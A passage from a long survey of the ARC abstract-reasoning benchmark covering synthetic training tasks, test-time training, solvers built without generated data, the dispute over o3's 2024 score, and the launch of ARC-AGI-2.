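RE-ARC can make many new examples, but only for its 400 rules, and the hidden tasks require other rules. Results from Nishat and colleagues give an idea of how large a gap this leaves. Their best model solved 54.4% of new tasks with familiar rules but at most 3.5% of ARC's own evaluation tasks, which are also harder.

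Practice on old rules may still help indirectly. *Continual-ARC* (2026) points out that RE-ARC expresses all its rules with the same 160 functions, so a system could learn these functions from some tasks and reuse them in others.

### Cutting old rules into smaller ones

Because every rule is available as a program, *Decomposing ARC Programs to Create Simpler Tasks* (2026) can make new tasks by splitting the programs. The method looks for steps in a DSL solution that produce a complete grid containing everything the later steps need, and cuts the program there. The first part becomes a task that outputs this intermediate grid, and the second part becomes a task that takes it as input.

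Suppose the program for the recolouring task first paints the larger shape and then erases the smaller one. After the painting step, the grid holds a red square and a red cell. One new task is to paint the larger shape in the colour of the smaller and leave both in place. The other is to erase the smaller of two shapes that start with the same colour.

The method produced 366 new tasks from the original training tasks, and 6,011 when these were combined with about 20,000 tasks that an earlier project, CodeIt, had made by mutating existing programs. Only 3,634 of the 6,011 have distinct programs. The new tasks have shorter programs on average, and the cuts often fall between mental steps that a person would regard as separate, so the pieces could serve as easier exercises on the way to the full task. The method misses many possible cuts because it recognizes only functions whose code explicitly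 declares that they return a grid. The work had not yet tested whether solvers improve by practising on the pieces.

These pieces are new rules in the sense that they may not match the rule of any original task. But someone who understands the whole task would learn little from them. The method can turn 400 rules into several hundred simpler ones without adding any new ideas.

Other researchers edit the programs to produce wrong answers. Beger and colleagues delete a few steps from a verifier so that its outputs look plausible but break the rule, then test whether a model detects the errors. *DiARC* (2026) replaces common patterns in the programs with their opposites and trains models to tell the resulting outputs from correct ones.

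*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) generates tasks without starting from old ones. It uses families of programs to construct 10,000 rules, then makes several tasks for each rule.

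## Training on synthetic tasks

By 2024, developers had begun asking language models to write tasks with rules beyond the 400 in RE-ARC, and they trained their systems on these tasks. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* reports that the top systems of both 2024 and 2025 trained on generated tasks.

### From 160 programs to 400,000 tasks

In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from 100 Python programs they wrote by hand and called seeds. Each seed covers one public training task from ARC-AGI-1 and contains an English explanation of the task, a function that generates random input grids, and a function that applies the rule to an input. A seed is much like one of Hodel's example generators with an explanation attached.

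To make a new task, a language model first reads the explanations of several seeds and writes an explanation for a task that changes or combines their ideas. Given the recolouring task and a task in which blocks fall to the bottom edge, the model might propose a task in which the larger shape takes the smaller one's colour and then falls. The software then finds the seeds whose explanations are most similar to the new one, and the model uses them as a pattern for writing the two functions. Finally, the software runs both functions to make the examples and drops programs that fail.

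The functions can contain any Python code, so the rules aren't limited to a list of operations as they would be in a DSL. But running the code doesn't ensure that two tasks have different rules. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* checked this for its own generator by comparing what 89,600 candidate programs did to a fixed collection of grids. About 39% duplicated another program's behavior, often after a rotation or reflection, although no two had the same code. The paper found no such check in the published descriptions of BARC, Li and colleagues' system, or of NVARC, the 2025 winner. Some of BARC's 400,000 tasks probably share a rule.

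Li and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, on the generated tasks. One learned to write a program for the rule, which they call induction, and the other learned to write the output grid directly, which they call transduction. Unlike a grid, a program can be tested on the solved examples. The system samples up to 20,000 programs per task and keeps those that reproduce every example, though about 9% of these still get the test input wrong. If no program passes, the system uses the transduction model's grid.

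Li and colleagues tested several versions on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, with two tries per task. The figures in brackets are results with test-time training, a short round of extra training on each test task.

| Generated training tasks | Writing programs | Writing grids | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, with GPT-4o-mini writing everything | 11.1% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| 100,000, with GPT-4 writing the explanations | 18.8% | 15.3% | 26.5% |
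| 200,000, from 160 seeds | 30.5% | 19.3% (29.8%) | 37.5% (43.3%) |
| 400,000, from mixed sources | 38.0% | 29.1% (39.3%) | 47.9% (54.4%) |

The two copies started from the same model and trained on the same material, but each missed most of the tasks the other solved. The copy that wrote programs did better at counting and at combining several ideas, while the copy that answered directly did better at judgements such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical.

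Several things changed between the rows. For example, the 60 additional seeds covered training tasks that the earlier models had failed, and the system sampled more programs. The last row includes 100,000 RE-ARC examples, but only for the copy that writes grids, which improved by about ten points without test-time training. The copy that writes programs improved by 7.5 points with no RE-ARC data, though it got twice as many samples. RE-ARC may well have helped, but these scores don't show by how much.

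### Practising on the test task

Test-time training trains the model on a task's solved examples. The recolouring task has two, so the software can hide the second example's output, have the model predict it from the first example, and adjust the model according to its errors. It can then repeat the process with the examples swapped. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* credits Akyürek and colleagues with showing that this kind of training improves accuracy on ARC.

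Two exercises are too few for training, so the software also makes copies of the task with rotated, mirrored or recoloured grids. It applies the same change to every example in a copy, because changing only one could leave the examples without a consistent rule. After training, the model answers the real question, and the software undoes the training before the next task. The method needs no outside material, since every test-taker gets the solved examples.

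A team called the ARChitects won the 2024 competition with 53.5% on the fully private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, up from a best score of 33% when the competition began. They first trained a language model to write grids as text, partly on generated tasks, then trained it again on each test task. The 53.5% score is for the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of the generated tasks.

NVARC later adopted the ARChitects' design, and *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* gives the settings of the model that the NVARC team released. For each task, the software makes 128 altered copies and trains a small add-on to the network on them, which takes 3 to 15 minutes. It then gives the model 16 rotated, mirrored or recoloured versions of the test input. The model writes its answer one cell at a time and assigns a probability to each possible colour. A search follows every sequence of colours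 whose probabilities multiply to at least 0.2, rather than always taking the likeliest colour. At most five complete grids per version can meet this threshold, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

The software turns all the surviving grids back to the original orientation and colours, and ranks them by

number of times the search found the grid − average surprise

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the grid, averaged over eight fresh versions of the task. The two grids with the highest scores become the two tries. This favours answers the model reaches in many versions of the task, which makes sense because rotating a puzzle shouldn't change its solution.

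Test-time training added about ten points to the scores of Li and colleagues' grid-writing model, both with 200,000 generated tasks and with 400,000. The Hanoi researchers ran NVARC's model without test-time training or search and had another language model choose among its answers. It scored 10.4% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, compared with an average of 29.0% for the normal method. That gap is larger, but part of it may come from the different way of choosing answers.

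### The winners of 2025 and 2026

NVARC, a team from the chip maker NVIDIA, won the 2025 competition with 24.03% on the fully private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Chollet and colleagues report that the ARChitects came second with 16.53%, using a new kind of model, and MindsAI came third with 12.64%. All three used some form of refinement at test time. NVIDIA attributes its win to synthetic data, test-time training and careful engineering.

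NVARC had a language model write both the puzzles and their code. Its training collection held 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic. Rotations, recolourings and similar changes expanded the collection to 3.26 million training samples. The team trained a version of Qwen3 with up to 4 billion parameters on these samples. They cut its vocabulary to 16 symbols, including the ten colours and a line break, because it would only read and write grids. Chollet and colleagues note that the full entry also had components based on the Tiny Recursive Model, a much smaller network.

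Generating more tasks is not difficult. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), whose title may suggest an official report, describes a solver and reports more than 2.3 million synthetic tasks. Its generators use symmetries, paths through the grid and cellular automata (patterns in which each cell changes according to its neighbours). They supplied the training data for a language model of about 200 million parameters.

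In 2026, scores were far higher than NVARC's. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% on the fully private tasks, within Kaggle's compute limits. Four teams passed it, according to Faisal. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same winning score.

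Faisal attributes the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation" but does not mention what the winning systems trained on. They may have used millions of generated tasks or none. The competition's rules require prizewinners to publish their solutions, so the answer should be in their code. Until someone checks, the 91.25% score is evidence that an offline system can solve nearly all the hidden tasks, but not for or against synthetic training.

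Better open models probably account for part of the rise. In November 2026, the Hanoi researchers reported 56.67% on the semi-private tasks with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a general reasoning model with downloadable weights. They had trimmed the model to fit the competition's hardware, using ARC training tasks to help decide which parts of the network to keep. Their score was roughly twice that of NVARC's model on the same tasks, and they didn't use NVARC's puzzles. But the model's makers may have trained it on ARC-like material, so the score may still depend on such training.

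### Solvers that do without generated tasks

CompressARC goes furthest in avoiding outside training. For each task, it starts with a network of 76,000 randomly set parameters and trains it on that task alone for about 20 minutes. It looks for the shortest description of the task's grids, on the theory that a short description is likely to capture the rule. The network then fills in the missing output. CompressARC solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks this way, though it also relies on certain symmetries that its designers built into the network.

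The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters and trains from scratch on ARC data. It guesses the output, then improves the guess in up to 16 rounds. Chollet and colleagues report that it scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports nearly the same results with a small transformer that trains for an hour and a half on one graphics card. The transformer learns from the training tasks and the solved examples of the evaluation tasks, without seeing the test answers.

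Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe AlexNot as an evolutionary search for programs that compress a task's grids. Hand-made detectors for Core Knowledge patterns guide the search, and it uses no neural network. AlexNot solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks in about 30 seconds of processor time each. Case and Danger call this on par with the top three teams of 2025, but those teams were scored on fully private tasks.

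The table separates the results by test set. The ARC-AGI-2 results for Vakde's transformer and CompressARC are presumably from the public set, though the sources do not specify this.

| Test set | Systems trained on many generated tasks | Systems that do without them |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | BARC 54.4% | TRM 45%, Vakde's transformer 44%, CompressARC 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1, fully private | ARChitects (2024) 53.5% | |
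| ARC-AGI-2, public evaluation | | AlexNot 13.3%, TRM 8%, Vakde's transformer 7%, CompressARC 4% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | NVARC 27.6% | |
| ARC-AGI-2, fully private | NVARC 24.0% | |

Only the first row allows a direct comparison. BARC leads TRM by about nine points in that row, but it uses two models with 8 billion parameters each, both pretrained on large amounts of text and code, so the lead can't be attributed to its 400,000 generated tasks alone. TRM and Vakde's transformer achieve most of BARC's score without generated tasks.

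On ARC-AGI-2, the small networks solve at most 8% of tasks, and NVARC solves about three times as many. The test sets differ, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. ARC-AGI-2's tasks combine more rules and steps, and a thousand training tasks may be too few for a network with no earlier training. However, Faisal reports that in 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private tasks. That is higher than NVARC's score on the same tasks. "From scratch" means that the network didn't start from an existing language model, so it may still have trained on generated tasks.

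Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC and reached 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. NVARC's released model alone averages 29.0% in the Hanoi researchers' runs, and repeated runs of the same set-up typically differ by about two points. AlexNot may have raised the score, but one run isn't enough to tell.

### Coverage or building blocks?

People disagree about what a system learns from generated tasks. On the coverage view, generated tasks fill the space of possible tasks in advance, so the adapting happens in the developers' data centre before the test. Chollet expressed this view in his 2024 remark about memorization and overlap. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* similarly argues that AI research can hit almost any abstract target with enough computing, synthetic data and search.

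On the building-blocks view, generated tasks teach an untrained network basic notions, such as what an object is, that people bring to their first ARC puzzle after years of watching objects move and collide. Chollet and colleagues intend the public training tasks to expose test-takers to all the Core Knowledge they need, so learning these notions from training tasks is within the spirit of the test. Generated tasks would only provide more examples of the same notions, and the system would still have to combine them in a new way for each hidden task.

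Li and colleagues offer the best-known evidence for building blocks. Scores hardly improved when they raised the number of seeds from 25 to 100 and held the number of generated tasks at 40,000, but kept rising when they generated more tasks from the same 100 seeds. They conjecture that each seed introduces a few core concepts and that a modest number of seeds covers nearly all the important ones.

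But a coverage theorist would expect the same curves. Generating more tasks from the same seeds fills the task space more densely, so more test tasks are close to a training task that helps with them. The language model also adds ideas that aren't in the seeds. When GPT-4 replaced GPT-4o-mini for the explanations, the combined score rose by seven points, although the number of generated tasks stayed at 100,000. The trained model may have learned more concepts from GPT-4's tasks, or those tasks may have been spread more widely over the space.

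The Hanoi researchers' experiments are more informative because they tested a model on both generated and real tasks. In one, they trained NVARC's model mostly on 36,000 tasks from 72 programs. Its success rate on new tasks from those programs rose from 5.8% to 61.7%, but on a sample of 30 real evaluation tasks, its correct answers went from 9 to 8 out of 47. This is consistent with training helping only where the training and test tasks overlap.

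This result doesn't refute the building-blocks view, since 72 programs provide only narrow training and the model may already have learned the relevant concepts from NVARC's puzzles. The researchers also tried broader training, with 95,993 tasks from 12,000 rules. None of the models they trained with synthetic tasks and ran alone did better than the one they trained only on real tasks, which averaged 31.7% on the semi-private set over 22 runs. Six runs of the models with synthetic training scored between 26.5% and 29.3%. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, but it's unlikely that all six runs would fall below the average by chance.

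One explanation is that the 12,000 rules don't look much like ARC, although the researchers took great care to make them differ from one another. Every input has exactly six colours and a small colour key along its border. The output is never larger than the input, and it has the same shape in about 10% of examples, compared with 70% in the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Each task also applies its steps in a fixed order, while ARC-AGI-2 tasks often have several rules that interact.

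The real tasks raised the model's average by 2.8 points, from 29.0%. There were only 1,147 different ones, but they included the 120 public evaluation tasks, which are the published tasks most similar to the hidden ones. It seems that a thousand hand-written tasks can help more than a hundred thousand generated ones, depending on the authors and the generator. That fits the coverage view well, because on that view training tasks help by resembling the test. Someone who favours building blocks could answer that the model learned notions that human authors use and the generators lack, such as colours with meanings of their own.

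Test-time training better supports the building-blocks view. A few minutes of extra training on two or three examples raised the grid-writing model's score by ten points, which shouldn't have happened if Li and colleagues' 400,000 tasks had covered the evaluation tasks. Thinking time also matters. With the same stored knowledge, Qwen3.8-27B, another open reasoning model, scored 9.9% on the semi-private tasks at its low effort setting and 26.8% at its highest.

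The program-writing model solves a task if it finds a correct program among 20,000 samples, so for the tasks it solves, a correct program usually has a probability of at least about 1 in 20,000. In terms of the earlier calculation, the model is then no more than about 14 bits away from a solution once it has seen the examples. Training and the examples provide nearly all the information needed to solve these tasks, and the search provides the rest. This figure can't be used to separate the contribution of recognizing a familiar puzzle from that of reasoning about a new one.

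Even if generated tasks do teach building blocks, a hundred thousand practice puzzles count as a great deal of experience in Chollet's terms, and a person needs none. The building-blocks view could be used to argue that these systems adapt to new tasks, but not that they learn efficiently.

For a sharper experiment, the developers could remove every generated task that needs both symmetry and counting, keep those that need only one, and retrain the system. If it had learned building blocks, it should still solve many real tasks that combine the two. If it depended on coverage, its score on those tasks should drop sharply, while its score on the others should stay about the same. Removing all symmetry tasks would not distinguish these explanations, because the score should drop under either one.

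An easier test would be to measure how far each evaluation task is from the nearest training task, for instance by how much of one solution program could be reused in the other, and check whether the success rate falls as the distance grows. The test would have to hold difficulty constant, since unusual tasks may also be harder. If any of the 2026 winners trained on generated tasks, their published solutions would be the best ones to use for both tests, because a system that solves nine tasks out of ten has enough successes to compare.

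## The dispute over o3's 2024 result

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved most of the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. o3 is a reasoning model, a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model that answers directly, had scored 5%. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. Within days, critics objected that OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC tasks and that the best score had cost thousands of dollars per task.

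### The scores

ARC Prize ran the tests at two settings that OpenAI chose. o3 made six attempts, or samples, per task at the cheaper setting and 1,024 at the expensive one. The scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a post by Chollet.

| Test set | Samples per task | Score | Tokens used | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $27 |
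| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |
| Public evaluation (400 tasks) | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $22 |
| Public evaluation (400 tasks) | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $1,900 |

OpenAI charges by the token, which is a word fragment, and the costs are calculated at $80 per million tokens. ARC Prize has changed this price more than once, so older accounts give different figures. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, reported $6,677 for the run that scored 82.8%, or about $17 per task. ARC Prize's table now lists $167 per task for the same run. The $167 figure looks left over from an earlier price change, since 111 million tokens at $80 per million come to about $22 per task. By comparison, ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task.

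On the semi-private tasks, each sample used about 56,000 tokens at either setting. The extra money therefore bought more attempts, not longer ones.

The semi-private set is meant to detect overfitting, which here would mean doing well on public tasks because the model had seen them in training. o3 scored seven points lower on the semi-private tasks than on the public evaluation tasks at the cheaper setting, and four points lower at the more expensive one. Gaps of that size could be due to chance, since there are only 100 semi-private tasks, or to a difference in difficulty between the two sets. The scores are therefore not clear evidence that o3 had memorized the public tasks.

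### What OpenAI disclosed about the training

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of the 400 tasks, but gave no further details at the time. On the broadcast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have said both that the company targets the benchmark and that it did no specific work for it, though his remark is hard to make out.

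An OpenAI employee later wrote online that the model was fully general and that the ARC tasks were a tiny fraction of its training material. The employee also said the company did no additional training on a specific domain after that. If so, describing o3 as "fine-tuned" on ARC, as many people did, is misleading because it suggests that OpenAI made a special version for the test.

Everything else about the training is inference. Some commentators took the 75% figure to mean that OpenAI had held back a quarter of the tasks to check progress. They suspected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts the same problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. That would train the model much more intensively than reading 300 solved puzzles, but it would still cover only 300 rules.

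It is also uncertain whether OpenAI used synthetic ARC-like tasks, as several of the 2024 contestants did. Chollet wrote that, as far as he could tell, it had not. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, had the same impression but was not certain. Neither had seen the training data. The employee's remark about a tiny fraction concerns only the public training tasks, so it does not rule out similar puzzles elsewhere in the training data. Nobody has produced evidence of such puzzles, but if o3 was trained on them, the disagreement about coverage and building blocks would apply to it as well.

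ARC Prize later described the disclosure slightly differently, as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". Taken literally, that could mean 600 of the 800 public tasks, including at least 200 from the public evaluation set. The wording is probably loose. If it is accurate, the two public scores would mean little, but the semi-private scores would be less affected.

### Does practice spoil the comparison?

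Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread* that viewers of the broadcast could easily have thought that o3 took the test without preparation, as a person would. It had already been trained on what he believed were hundreds of public examples. He also quoted Thomas Wolf, a cofounder of the AI company Hugging Face, who had hoped that a model approaching general intelligence would not need training on the particular task.

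Chollet answered that the public training set exists for this purpose. Marcus accepted that the procedure was within the rules and objected mainly to the impression OpenAI had given. The procedure could still make a comparison unfair, depending on whom o3 is compared with.

People need no practice tasks, so comparing o3 with them seems unfair. In Chollet's formula, the 300 tasks o3 trained on count as experience and should lower the estimate of its intelligence. But o3 had also trained on an enormous amount of other material, so even without those tasks it would have had far more experience than any person.

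*ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a different objection, that o3's score is not comparable with those of models that had no ARC training. This seems right, since some of the large gap between GPT-4o and o3 could come from practice with the format, such as learning to write out a grid exactly. Marcus added that the published graphs made the jump look bigger by leaving out other groups' results, including one from MIT about halfway between o3 and its predecessor o1.

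A commenter on the LessWrong post replied that earlier champions had trained on ARC far more than o3 had. The ARChitects, for example, relied on generated tasks and test-time training to score 53.5%. If OpenAI's account is complete, o3 did better with less ARC-specific practice. But o3 did not have to meet the competition's computing limits, so the comparison is unfair to the earlier champions.

The unanswered objection is that there was no control. Marcus credits the scientist Adan Becerra with pointing out that OpenAI should have shown results for a model without the ARC training, and reports that Chollet publicly agreed. ARC Prize acknowledged in its post that it had not yet tested such a model, and so could not tell how much of the score was due to ARC data. There may have been no such model to test. If OpenAI had mixed the 300 tasks into o3's general training, it would have had to repeat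 part of that training without them to create one.

### Is heavy sampling a form of search?

Mitchell at first called o3's method "brute-force compute" because it used 1,024 samples per task. She later preferred "heuristic search", since a trained model generates each attempt instead of going through all the possibilities. Chollet also thought o3 searches, but he saw this as its strength. On his account, each chain of thought is a program written in ordinary language, and o3 looks for one that solves the task, perhaps with a second model judging the candidates. He argued that older language models could only fetch stored programs, whereas o3 could combine pieces of them into a new one.

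Chollet said this was speculation. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, disagreed and thought o3 could be one language model producing text, with no search procedure around it. OpenAI had not explained how o3 works.

Mitchell understood that o3 attempts a task several times independently and returns the most common answer. With this method, extra samples may not help if a wrong answer is more common than the correct one. Suppose the correct grid appears in 1% of the samples and one particular wrong grid in 5%. Out of 1,024 samples, the correct grid gets about ten votes and the wrong one about fifty, so the vote favors the wrong grid. The program-writing model that Li and colleagues trained can pick out a rare program that works, because it tests every program on the solved examples. If o3 relied on voting, its correct answers had to be among its most common ones.

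The scores also suggest that most of o3's success did not depend on massive sampling. Six samples were enough for 75.7%, and using about 170 times as many added only 12 points. Later models have passed o3's score at a far lower cost per task. A single sample could still contain a good deal of trial and error, though, since at 56,000 tokens it is about as long as a short novel.

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) made the fullest case that o3's score is not evidence of intelligence. Pfister and Jud both worked at Lab42, a Swiss institute that had hosted earlier ARC competitions. They argue that two features of ARC make it much easier than most real problems. First, a small, fixed set of operations, such as those in Hodel's DSL, can express all the Core Knowledge that the tasks require, so a solver never has to work out how to frame the problem.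 Second, every task comes with solved examples, so a solver can test as many candidate rules as its computing resources allow before it answers. In real problems, a wrong attempt often has consequences, as when someone spoils a drink by pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine.

Pfister and Jud conclude that o3 succeeded by "massive trialling" of known operations. This part of their argument is weak because a rule as long as Hodel's median verifier allows about 5 × 10³⁹ possible combinations of functions. A solver needs to know which few are worth trying, and choosing them may be what requires intelligence. Pfister and Jud also rely on Chollet's guess about how o3 works. Even if he is right, o3's programs are in ordinary language, so a computer cannot run them on the examples as it would run code.

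Pfister and Jud's criticism of the format does not depend on how o3 works. Anyone building a system for ARC knows that the answer will be a grid and that the examples are there to check it. Pfister and Jud would rather place each system in several unfamiliar simulated worlds, such as a base on Mars or a universe with four dimensions of space, and measure how efficiently it reaches its goals. No system would enter the same world twice. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are slightly closer to this.

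### The o3 that the public received

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium effort. At high effort, it returned answers for only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because o3 had answered too few tasks. The 82% probably overstates its accuracy on the full set, since the tasks it answered tended to be the easier ones. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, treated the difference from the December 2024 result as a failure to replicate.

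But OpenAI had confirmed to ARC Prize that this was a different model. It could read images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. It could not use as much computing power per task as the December version, which ARC Prize now calls o3-preview. OpenAI said it had not directly trained the released model on ARC, although the model had probably come across the public tasks indirectly. Given all these differences, it is unclear how much of the drop from 75.7% to 53% came from the missing ARC training.

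Some readers wondered how OpenAI could have removed the ARC tasks from a model it had described as fully general, since models are hard to make unlearn things. OpenAI may have trained the released version separately, or started from a copy saved before training on the ARC tasks. The readers' more suspicious explanation was that the company had prepared o3-preview specially for the test. OpenAI's public statements don't settle which explanation is correct.

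The retest does show that a closely related model could solve about half of the semi-private tasks without direct training on ARC. The ARChitects scored about the same on a different hidden set. The same model solved less than 3% of the semi-private tasks in ARC-AGI-2, the harder version, so whatever ability it had mostly did not carry over.

### Errors on large grids

Some of o3's failures may have had little to do with finding rules. The AI researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar, writing as anokas, argues in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* that language models do worse as grids get larger, even if the puzzle is no harder. The models read a grid as rows of digits, so two cells that touch vertically can be far apart in the text. On a large grid, a model has to keep track of hundreds of digits and copy most of them without a mistake.

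To test this, Bober-Irizar doubled every row and column of a task, which turns each cell into a 2-by-2 block but leaves the rule practically unchanged. In one example, the smaller model o1-mini solved the original but consistently failed the enlarged copy. He found that grid size had a stronger effect on models smaller than o3.

This makes a failed task hard to interpret, because a model that understands the rule can still fail by skipping a row. A person who had to read the puzzle as a list of numbers might well make the same mistake.

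### Did o3 find the intended rule?

A model can also produce a correct grid without having learned the concepts behind the task. Mitchell compared o3 with a neural network that had learned to play the video game Breakout very well. The network did much worse when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, so it apparently hadn't learned what a paddle or a ball is. She wanted to know whether o3 had learned the concepts behind ARC or something equally fragile.

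Mitchell had already helped to build a test for this. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "count" and "same and different". Each concept has ten hand-written tasks with three test inputs each, for a total of 480 test inputs. The tasks are meant to be easy for people, and each group uses its concept in many different ways. Someone who has the concept should be able to solve nearly all the tasks in its group.

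Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), including Mitchell, used this test on the released o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They gave each model one try per test input and asked for the output grid and the rule in plain English. Team members then classified each rule as the one the task's designers intended, an unintended one that still fits the solved examples, or one that doesn't fit them.

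In one task, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fits all the examples, but the numbers are just labels for the colours, and here the rule produced a wrong answer.

The table shows the results for text input, with medium reasoning effort and the option to run Python code. The human figures come from the original ConceptARC study, in which people saw pictures. The last three columns break down only the correct grids.

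| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Rule that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

o3 did slightly better than people on the grids, but 27% of its correct answers came with a rule other than the intended one. For people, the figure was 9% of the rules that the team could classify. (Beger and colleagues give about 7%, because they also count the correct answers whose rules were missing or unclear.)

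In the same data, o3 produced 363 correct grids and 117 incorrect ones. The percentages in each group imply that it gave the intended rule about 275 times, and 96% of those grids were correct. It gave an unintended rule that still fit the examples about 137 times, and only 55% of those grids were correct. About half of o3's incorrect grids came from these unintended rules, so a rule that fits the examples does not necessarily work on the next input.

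These results depend on human judgement, but any two annotators agreed about 85% of the time on a sample of 192 rules, so a gap as wide as 27% against 9% is hard to dismiss. A more serious problem is that a model may state one rule and use another. Beger and colleagues found that o3's rule matched its grid in 98% of cases, but o3 could have produced the grid first and described it afterwards. The models were also inconsistent. When o3 repeated 48 test inputs three times, its rules stayed in the same category for only 54% of the inputs, although the overall proportions hardly changed.

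The comparison with people is also flawed because the models saw digits and people saw colours. Someone working from digits might also notice that the larger number always wins. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. When o3 was given pictures, it got only 29.2% of the grids right, even with Python, but stated the intended rule for 40% of the test inputs. It often misjudged the size of the grid or the position of an object. For pictures, the score understates how often the model found the rule, much as Bober-Irizar suspected for large grids.

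The study gives little reason to think that o3 remembered the answers, because a strange rule about colour numbers looks like something a model makes up while working on a puzzle. However, the original tasks have been public since 2023, and *ConceptARC at Scale* warns that recent models may have been trained on them.

Beger and colleagues also tested more directly for familiarity with ARC's format. They gave a later model, GPT-5.2, the public evaluation tasks with each digit replaced by a symbol, such as "?" for 1. Its score fell from 77% and 81% in two runs to 63% and 67% on ARC-AGI-1, and from about 23% to about 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They conclude that training on ARC tasks had overfitted the model to the usual digits. That is plausible, and Gemini 3 later used ARC's colour code without being given it. But language models are also trained on many other tables of digits, and for that reason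 alone they may process rows of punctuation less accurately.

### The missing experiments

Testing the same model with and without the 300 ARC tasks in its training, at both six and 1,024 samples, would have settled much of the dispute. ARC Prize has published the two runs with those tasks in training. The April retest can't replace either of the other two runs because OpenAI had changed too much else.

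By then, methods built for ARC could also solve many of the hidden tasks. In his December post, Chollet wrote that simple enumeration could have achieved up to 50% on ARC-AGI-1 years earlier, and that a large ensemble of low-compute contest entries could now solve 81% of the fully private tasks. o3's score of 75.7% at the cheaper setting could in principle have come entirely from tasks that such methods could already solve. The new finding was that one general model could do about as well as a large collection of specialized programs.

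If the 300 public tasks were the only ARC-like material in o3's training, o3 must have worked out many rules that it had not practised. Those 300 tasks cover only a small part of the possible rules, and Li and colleagues needed 400,000 generated tasks to reach 54.4% on the public evaluation set. If OpenAI also trained o3 on large numbers of similar puzzles, the hidden tasks may have been new only in their details. Chollet's impression that OpenAI did not do this is the best public evidence, but he had not seen the training data. A full account from OpenAI of the puzzles in that data would do more to settle the question than another test score.

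## ARC-AGI-2: harder hand-written tasks and signs of familiarity

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Seven weeks later, no tested system had scored higher than the released o3, at about 3%. Sixteen months after the launch, Claude Opus 5, a commercial model from Anthropic, solved about 90% of the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize believes that such models had become familiar with this type of puzzle by then, which keeping the individual tasks secret cannot prevent.

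### Faults in the first version

Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in late 2021, three years before o3. One reason was that the first version's tasks were vulnerable to brute-force search, which the best entry of 2020 had used to solve 20% of the fully private tasks. Chollet and colleagues report that a later analysis pooled all of that year's entries and found that 49% of the tasks had been solved by at least one team. Most of the successful entries used some form of brute-force search.

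Search worked so well because most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two steps of reasoning, a figure given in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field. A single step for a person may take several functions in Hodel's DSL, but a contestant can write each common step as one operation. With 160 such operations, there are only 25,760 programs of one or two steps, and a computer testing 10,000 programs a second can try them all in under three seconds.

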